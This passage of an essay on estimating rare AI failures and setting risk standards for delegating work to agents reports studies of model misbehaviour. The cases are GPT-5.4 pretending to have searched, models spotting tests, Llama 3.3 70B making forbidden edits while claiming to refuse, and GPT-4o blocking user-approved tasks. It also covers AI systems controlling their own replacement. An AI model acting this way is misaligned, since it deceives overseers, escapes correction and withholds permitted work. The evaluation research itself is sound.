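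Angell and colleagues tried this on 313 harmful requests and five open models, and on 20 questions designed to tempt two of the models into flattery or invented facts. The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears on average only once in 10,000 ordinary samples, and there is a 37% chance that it doesn't appear at all.

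When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests, but after 10,000 attempts at each, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The AI judge that graded the answers may have wrongly flagged some of these, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. When failures are very rare, false positives can outnumber them even at an error rate that would be negligible in an ordinary test.

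Small changes in wording can also greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. They could predict the worst risk among unseen rewrites quite well from a sample of 30%, but rewrites of the same request could appear in both the sample and the unseen set, which makes the task easier than predicting how a model will respond to a new kind of request.

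The method requires access to the model's weights, so a customer of a closed model can't use it. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers, not on long tasks carried out by agents. The method can also miss a kind of failure that the altered copy rarely produces. For example, weakening refusals makes forbidden answers more common, but it may not make an agent more likely to delete the wrong file.

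Other methods search for the inputs on which a model tends to fail. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns where errors cluster, draws more tests from those areas and corrects for the uneven sampling. It estimates error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. At a rate of 0.01%, ordinary random sampling would need about 100 million tests to match that precision.

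In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages, using only a model's answers. For example, they might find the tenth of prompts that produce the longest answers, generate variations whose answers also exceed that length, and then find the top tenth of those. Three such stages reach a length that only 1 in 1,000 prompts would produce (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). They estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. But they generated the prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results don't show how often the behaviour would occur among real users.

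### What these methods leave out

Every estimate in this section applies to a particular population of inputs, and people may use the system on a different one. A software update can also introduce new kinds of input, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical guarantees for agents depend on assumptions that the tests don't check.

Developers can narrow the gap between testing and deployment by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model, removes the last answer and has a new model write a replacement. Forecasts of how often the new model would misbehave after release were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

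The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. In 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations, instead of the predicted 1.7, the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test environment and the real one. Over all 20 types of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, though they usually did better where the rate had changed substantially.

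Even realistic simulated conversations can miss rare failures if the sample is too small. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10%, yet 100 million real conversations would include about ten such catastrophes.

An adversary chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random. If one message in 10 million causes the refund agent to pay a false claim, ordinary customers will almost never send it. But a fraudster who finds that message can send it 1,000 times in an afternoon, so the 1 in 10 million rate no longer predicts how often the agent will pay false claims. Jones and colleagues tested attackers who don't adjust their requests in response to the model's answers, and left attackers who do to later work.

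A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell test transcripts from real conversations. It classified 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The model can therefore usually tell the difference when asked, but this doesn't show that it behaves better when it notices. In tests of whether it would deceive or cheat, its reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. If a model misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it, even a million tests without a failure provide no upper limit on how often it will misbehave in use.

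Models found simulated conversations much harder to recognise as tests, and their rates of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Simulated conversations are therefore better evidence about ordinary behaviour, though a model could still learn to spot any remaining differences.

Finally, a test detects only the kinds of failure it is designed to check for. In Khurdi's benchmark, the original checks tested whether the agent had completed the task and left the protected status field alone. On the task that needed the review board's approval, the three held-out models did damage in 20 runs, but 18 of those runs passed the original checks because the agents had altered fields other than the status field. Llama 3.3 70B also made a forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while stating that it had refused, so a tester who read only its final message would have recorded those 12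 runs as safe refusals.

Even a correct count of failures doesn't show how much harm they do, which is hard to estimate when losses have a heavy tail. The shop's 1,000 clean-up jobs might support an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of wrong deletions, but they can't show whether the first wrong deletion will remove a duplicate photo or the only copy of the customer database.

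## Choosing between average, tail and worst-case standards for delegation

Suppose the shop has tested an agent as well as it can and knows roughly how often it fails and what the failures cost. The shop still has to decide which figure to use when choosing whether to give the agent the job, because an agent that does well on average can still cause ruinous losses in a single month.

### Four standards

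A company can set its limit on any of four figures:

1. The mean loss is the average over all outcomes.
2. A high quantile is the loss that a stated share of outcomes, such as 99.9%, does not exceed.
3. The expected shortfall is the average loss in a stated worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 0.1%.
4. A worst-case bound is the most the agent can lose on any input in a stated set, such as every message a customer could send.

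Two hypothetical agents, C and D, each lose $1 per action on average. With each action, C has a 1% chance of losing $100, and D has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $100,000.

| Loss per action | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1 | $1 |
| 99.9% quantile | $100 | $0 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% | $100 | $1,000 |
| Largest possible loss | $100 | $100,000 |

In a million actions, agent D causes about ten losses of $100,000. The worst 0.1% of its actions (1,000 actions) include those ten losses and 990 actions that cost nothing, so their average cost is $1,000. Agent C causes about 10,000 losses of $100, so its worst 1,000 actions all cost $100.

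The two agents are equally good by mean loss. Expected shortfall and the largest possible loss both favour C, but the quantile makes D look perfectly safe. As Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain in *Expected Shortfall*, a quantile is the smallest loss within the worst cases, so it does not reflect how serious the other losses in those cases are.

The best-known criticism of quantiles goes back to *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), which proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have. Larger losses should never lower the measure, doubling every loss should double it, and setting cash aside should lower it by that amount. Quantiles can violate the fourth property, subadditivity, which requires that the risk of two activities together never exceed the sum of their separate risks.

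Agent D's 99.9% loss quantile jumps from zero to $100,000 after about a hundred actions, because the chance of any loss is just under 0.1% over 100 actions and just above 0.1% over 101. If 101 departments each used agent D once, each could truthfully report a quantile of zero, while the company's quantile was $100,000. Acerbi and Tasche describe a bank whose branches each hold enough capital for their own risk, although the bank as a whole does not have enough.

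Expected shortfall avoids this problem. For the 101 actions together, it is about $100,000, slightly less than 101 times $1,000. But the mean and the largest possible loss also have all four properties, so the criticism rules out the quantile but gives no reason to prefer any one of the other three measures.

Expected shortfall is also easy to miscalculate when most actions cost nothing. An analyst might mistakenly average all the losses at or above the quantile. For agent D the quantile is zero, so that average covers every action and comes to $1. Acerbi and Tasche's definition averages exactly the worst 0.1%, even if that means including only some of the actions that cost nothing.

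Expected shortfall can hide a disaster even when it is defined correctly. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that if failures are rarer than the chosen worst fraction, expected shortfall is exactly proportional to the mean. Agent D's expected shortfall is its mean loss divided by 0.001. An agent with a 1 in 10 million chance of losing $10 million would also have a mean loss of $1 and an expected shortfall of $1,000, so neither figure would distinguish it from D.

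The comparison also depends on the period. Over a month of 10,000 independent actions, the figures are:

| Loss per month | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 99% quantile | about $12,400 | $100,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | about $12,800 | about $148,000 |
| Largest possible loss | $1 million | $1 billion |

Over a month, the quantile also favours agent C, because agent D has about a 10% chance of causing at least one disaster in that time. A company that sets a tail limit therefore has to state the period along with the amount. The period should roughly match the time the company would have to survive on its own money before it could recover from a loss.

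The $1 billion worst case is correct but useless, since D would have to fail on all 10,000 actions to reach it. A worst-case bound works best when software enforces it, as with the daily budget described earlier. Such a bound requires no probabilities and holds even for messages nobody thought to test, but it covers only the kind of loss the software limits.

Tail standards also require a lot of testing. The shop would need about 100,000 actions to see one of agent D's losses. The sampling method in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* concentrates tests on the steps that most affect the worst outcomes. On small test problems, it needed a quarter to half as many queries as running every task from start to finish. Even if the shop could cut its testing to a quarter, it would still need about 25,000 actions.

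### A safety score that multiplies

Published tests of agents mostly report averages. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure more than that. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general tasks, such as web research, from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted each task five times.

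One of their twelve measures shows what average accuracy hides. For each task they calculate:

consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)²

Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of runs. The first always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The second succeeds in 80% of runs on every task, so its consistency is 0.36. A business could give the first agent only the tasks it always gets right, but the second has no such tasks. Consistency doesn't limit harm, though, because an agent that makes the same $100,000 mistake every time is also perfectly consistent.

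Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy had improved much faster than their overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness to changes such as reworded instructions, and how well the agent's confidence predicts its success. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA, though they show small gains on τ-bench. The researchers also corrected the consistency formula, which had given a zero to any task with mixed results, and blocked several ways for agents to look up the answers, so scores from their first version are not comparable with the current ones.

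They score safety with a product:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues attribute the definition of risk as probability times consequence to Kaplan and Garrick, who called it misleading. But Rabanser and colleagues do keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it with the other measures would hide rare, severe failures. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

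Keeping the safety score separate is sensible but doesn't solve the problem, because the score is already an average. The agent in their example would score 0.99. So would an agent that committed a minor violation in 4% of tasks, because violations are weighted 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity, and one severe violation counts as much as four minor ones. If exposing a customer's data is 1,000 times as bad as a small overcharge, the score understates the difference by a factor of 250. On the Princeton tracker, 14 of the 15 agents have safety scores of 0.90 or higher, and the scores alone don't show which of them might do something disastrous.

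The test is also small. Each model runs through 26 customer-service tasks five times, which gives 130 conversations, so a severe violation that occurs in one conversation out of 200 has about an even chance of never appearing. An AI model judges the violations, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces errors.

One recommendation is to set stricter standards for agents that act alone. A coding assistant that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful if a programmer checks its work, while the same success rate may be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds without review. This is good advice, but a 90% success rate doesn't measure the losses from the other 10%, so a company also needs a limit on those losses.

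### Low stakes and high stakes

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between low-stakes and high-stakes settings, which helps in choosing a standard. In a low-stakes setting, only average performance over a long period matters, and developers can collect new data and retrain the system before its mistakes add up to something serious. In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can do too much damage for later retraining to help.

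Christiano intended the distinction mainly for research. If the stakes are low, developers don't have to anticipate every strange input. The agent may handle a new kind of request badly for a while, but developers can train it on those requests as they arrive. He states the goal as a limit on how far the system falls short of one that always does what its developers want:

total shortfall ≤ constant × largest effect of one decision × delay before retraining × √(number of decisions)

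If the number of decisions quadruples, the limit on the total shortfall only doubles, so the limit per decision halves. Mathematicians have proved limits of this form for learning systems simpler than neural networks, and Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks. In *low vs high stakes alignment*, the blogger awestover suggests a delay of one to three months.

Suppose an AI agent handles refunds of up to $50 each, and the shop takes a month to correct a faulty agent. If the agent makes 10,000 decisions in that month, it could lose up to $500,000, which makes the task high-stakes for a shop with $50,000 in the bank. If staff can spot and stop a faulty agent within a day, it makes only about 333 decisions and can lose at most about $17,000. The task is then much closer to low stakes, even though the agent is no better. A company can often make an average-based standard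 acceptable by limiting the size of each loss and correcting faults faster.

The stakes also depend on the size of the business using the agent. A large chain can judge agent D mainly by its mean loss, but one loss would bankrupt a single shop, so the shop needs a tail limit or a worst-case bound.

In the most extreme cases, nobody can absorb the loss. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, Christiano describes people delegating so much work to AI systems that the systems control the means of their own replacement. Eventually, he says, "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes." Good average performance up to that point would not protect people, because they could no longer retrain the systems after a failure.

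Many small decisions can also lead to a disaster. Christiano considers a world in which safeguards make every large change happen slowly, over thousands of small steps. If people can't understand what the steps are for, conditions could get steadily worse even though no single step does much damage. Low stakes give people time to correct a system, but they still have to notice that something is wrong.

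### The case for expected utility

A defender of expected utility can object that these extra standards are unnecessary. A company can list complete outcomes, including months in which everything fails at once and the month in which it closes, and weight each by its probability and by how bad it would be. The calculation then already covers heavy tails, correlated errors and irreversible losses, so a separate tail limit would count the same danger twice.

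The result also depends on the owner's wealth. For an owner with logarithmic utility and $200,000, agent D's risk is as bad as a certain loss of about $1.39 per action, compared with $1.00 for agent C. That owner should be willing to pay up to 39 cents more per action to use C. For a chain with $100 million, the difference is less than a tenth of a cent. A fixed limit of $500 on expected shortfall would rule out D for both owners, even though the choice makes almost no difference to the chain.

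Tail limits can also increase the number of people harmed. Suppose a hospital group is choosing between two triage systems. The first harms 100 patients every year. The second harms nobody in 19 years out of 20 and 1,000 patients in the other, for an average of 50 a year. A limit on harm in the worst 1% of years would favour the first system, even though it harms 50 more patients a year on average. Those patients are harmed just as badly as the ones in the second system's bad year, but most of their injuries will get no news coverage.

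Expected shortfall can lead to absurd choices if it is the only standard. Measured over the worst 10% of outcomes, a certain loss of $50 has an expected shortfall of $50, and a 10% chance of losing $60 has an expected shortfall of $60. A manager who followed the standard would therefore choose the certain loss, which is more than eight times as costly on average. Now suppose the task comes up on only one day in ten. In the morning, before anyone knows whether it will come up, the expected shortfalls are $50 and $6, so the manager would plan to take the gamble, then switch to the certain loss when the task arrived.

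Strict worst-case rules forbid almost everything. An AI agent that can send email could send the customer list to a competitor, but so could a clerk. A company that approved only activities with no possible disaster could not drive a van, hire a bookkeeper or open to the public. A rule that merely puts safety ahead of every other benefit is little better, because it would require spending any amount of money to reduce a one-in-a-trillion risk to one in two trillion.

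A strict rule about particular actions doesn't have to stop an AI agent from doing useful work, though a badly designed rule can stop nearly all of it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested two ways to make agents pause before risky actions, instructing them to pause and enforcing the pause with software. Their scenarios included 120 that were hazardous and 24 in which the user had already given explicit approval. With neither method, GPT-4o blocked 53% of the hazardous actions and completed 19 of the 24 approved tasks. With the instruction, it blocked 83% but completed only one approved task. The instruction didn't have this effect on every model, and GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models became both safer and more useful. With the enforcement software, GPT-4o blocked 90% of the hazardous actions and completed 22 approved tasks.

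The defender is right about a complete calculation, but the shop doesn't have one. If it tries agent D for 10,000 actions, it has about a 90% chance of seeing no loss, in which case its estimate depends mostly on what it assumed beforehand. A spending limit works the same way whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. Tail limits and worst-case bounds are therefore most useful when a company has little reason to trust its own probabilities. A tail limit would be a mistake for the hospital group, which knows both distributions in the example.

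Expected utility also depends on whose utility counts. If agent D loses $100,000 and the shop has only $50,000, the shop closes and its suppliers or customers bear the rest. The owner can calculate their own interests perfectly and still accept too much risk. A government could correct this by making the owner buy insurance for the full amount, or by limiting tail risk directly.

### The human baseline

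If a company refuses to delegate a task to an AI agent, people will usually do it instead, and they also make mistakes. When an agent fails a standard, the people who replace it may fail by a wider margin.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

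Waymo's own figures are more favourable. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the same estimated reduction at 82%. Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports that the company claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

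These comparisons are reliable only if the human drivers are on similar roads and both sets of figures include the same kinds of crash. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. An average over several cities can also hide worse results in one of them, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as the exception. Still, the human rate in the insurers' study is more than three times Waymo's, so only a large error in the comparison could reverse the result.

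The evidence is much weaker for the worst outcomes. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles of average human driving would include only about three deaths. Even a perfect record over that distance would be limited evidence about deaths.

Average crash rates also don't show how errors are correlated. Human drivers mostly crash one at a time, although an icy road or a holiday weekend can affect many of them at once. Waymo's cars share software, and the San Francisco blackout showed that one unusual event can delay hundreds of them together. A faulty update could in principle cause many crashes on the same day.

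Waymo estimates that its cars avoid about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet-wide fault that caused 1,000 injury crashes would have to occur about once every 320 million miles to cancel that benefit. A city that judged by average harm should accept the robotaxis unless it expected such faults at least that often. If it judged only by the worst case, it might keep human drivers and accept more injuries every year.

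The city could do better than either extreme by requiring Waymo to release updates to a few cars first, which limits how many can fail together while keeping most of the average benefit. Likewise, if the shop's clerks make twice as many refund errors as the agent on average but never make 10,000 in a month, the shop should look for a way to limit how many errors the agent can make in a month before it gives the work back to the clerks.

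### A delegation decision worked through

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, offer a good model for such decisions. They evaluate an agent together with the people who check it, and look for the cheapest arrangement that meets a required level of reliability. A company can add a limit on tail losses, such as a maximum expected shortfall. They calculate reliability from four quantities:

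reliability = share of work accepted without review × accuracy on that work + share reviewed × accuracy after review

In the main example, 16 systems answered 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, the pair mentioned earlier, had almost the same unaided accuracy but needed very different amounts of review. A system needs less review if it is less confident when it is wrong, because people can concentrate on the answers it is unsure of.

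Suppose the shop wants to give three tasks to an agent that costs 5 cents per decision. With invented figures, the choices look like this:

| | Small refunds | Large refunds | Deleting old records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per month | 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Staff time per decision | $1 | $10 | $5 |
| Error rate of staff | 2% | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Error rate of agent | 1%, but 100% in one month out of 100 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
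| Loss per error | $20 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected monthly cost with staff | $14,000 | $3,000 | $1,400 |
| Expected monthly cost with agent | $4,480 | $10,005 | $410 |

The shop has $50,000 in the bank and adopts three rules. The agent must have a lower expected cost than staff on each task. Its expected shortfall, the average loss over all tasks in the worst 1% of months, must not exceed $25,000. A person must approve any irreversible action. The shop should write these rules down before it sees the test results. *agent-risk* (2026) warns that a company could otherwise choose a definition of loss or a margin that favours approval.

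The expected-benefit rule excludes large refunds because the agent would cost $7,000 a month more than staff on that task. The shop has to test each task separately to find this, since the agent would have passed on the combined total for all three tasks, at about $14,900 a month compared with $18,400 for staff.

Small refunds pass the first rule by a wide margin but fail the tail limit, because in the worst 1% of months the agent would lose $200,000. The shop can fix this by having staff check 20 refunds a day, which costs $600 a month. If every decision is wrong, they will notice by the end of the first day and give the work back to the clerks. The loss in a bad month then falls to $10,500 at most. Meeting the tail limit costs nothing in this case because the checks prevent more than $600 in expected losses, lowering the expected cost of small refunds from $4,480 to about $3,220.

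The result depends on how often the bad update occurs. If it came only once in 1,000 months, the daily checks would cost about $400 a month more than they saved. The shop might also fail to see that it needed them, because each disastrous month would be averaged with nine ordinary ones. Without checks, the expected shortfall in the worst 1% of months would therefore be about $22,000, which is within the limit, yet the shop would have an 11% chance of going bankrupt within ten years. To rule out that danger, it should set its limit on the worst 0.1% of months, where the expected shortfall would be $200,000.

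Deleting old records passes the first two rules because the agent is much cheaper than staff and the expected shortfall for deletions and small refunds together is about $23,000. Only the approval rule restricts it. Approvals cost $2 each, or $400 a month. If reviewers catch nine mistakes in ten, they prevent $360 of expected losses a month. With that catch rate, the rule costs the shop a net $40 a month on average and cuts the chance of losing irreplaceable records within a year from 21% to about 2%.

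| Arrangement | Expected monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Staff do everything | $18,400 |
| Agent does everything | $14,900 |
| Agent does only small refunds and deletions | $7,900 |
| Staff also check 20 small refunds a day | $6,600 |
| Staff also approve every deletion | $6,700 |

The shop would have good reason to consider the approval rule redundant if it knew the error rate, because the expected-utility calculation already includes the $20,000 loss. But it would need about 30,000 deletions without a mistake to support a rate of 1 in 10,000, and at 200 a month that would take more than 12 years. If the true rate is 3 in 10,000, approval pays for itself as long as reviewers catch at least a third of the mistakes. They might not, if they have grown used to clicking "approve". Keeping deleted records for 30 days, as suggested earlier, would be a better solution, because the shop could then stop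 asking for approval.

The shop also has to test the arrangement on new cases. Chatrath and colleagues use one set of cases to choose the rule for sending work to people, fix the rule, and then test it on another set. They approve the system only if every reliability value the test leaves plausible is above the required level, so the number of test cases matters. Suppose the shop will accept an error rate of at most 1.5% on small refunds in ordinary months. An agent that makes ten errors in 1,000 test cases doesn't qualify, because its true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.7%. An agent that makes 30 errors in 3,000 cases has the same observed rate of 1%, but it qualifies because its true rate is unlikely to be above 1.4%.
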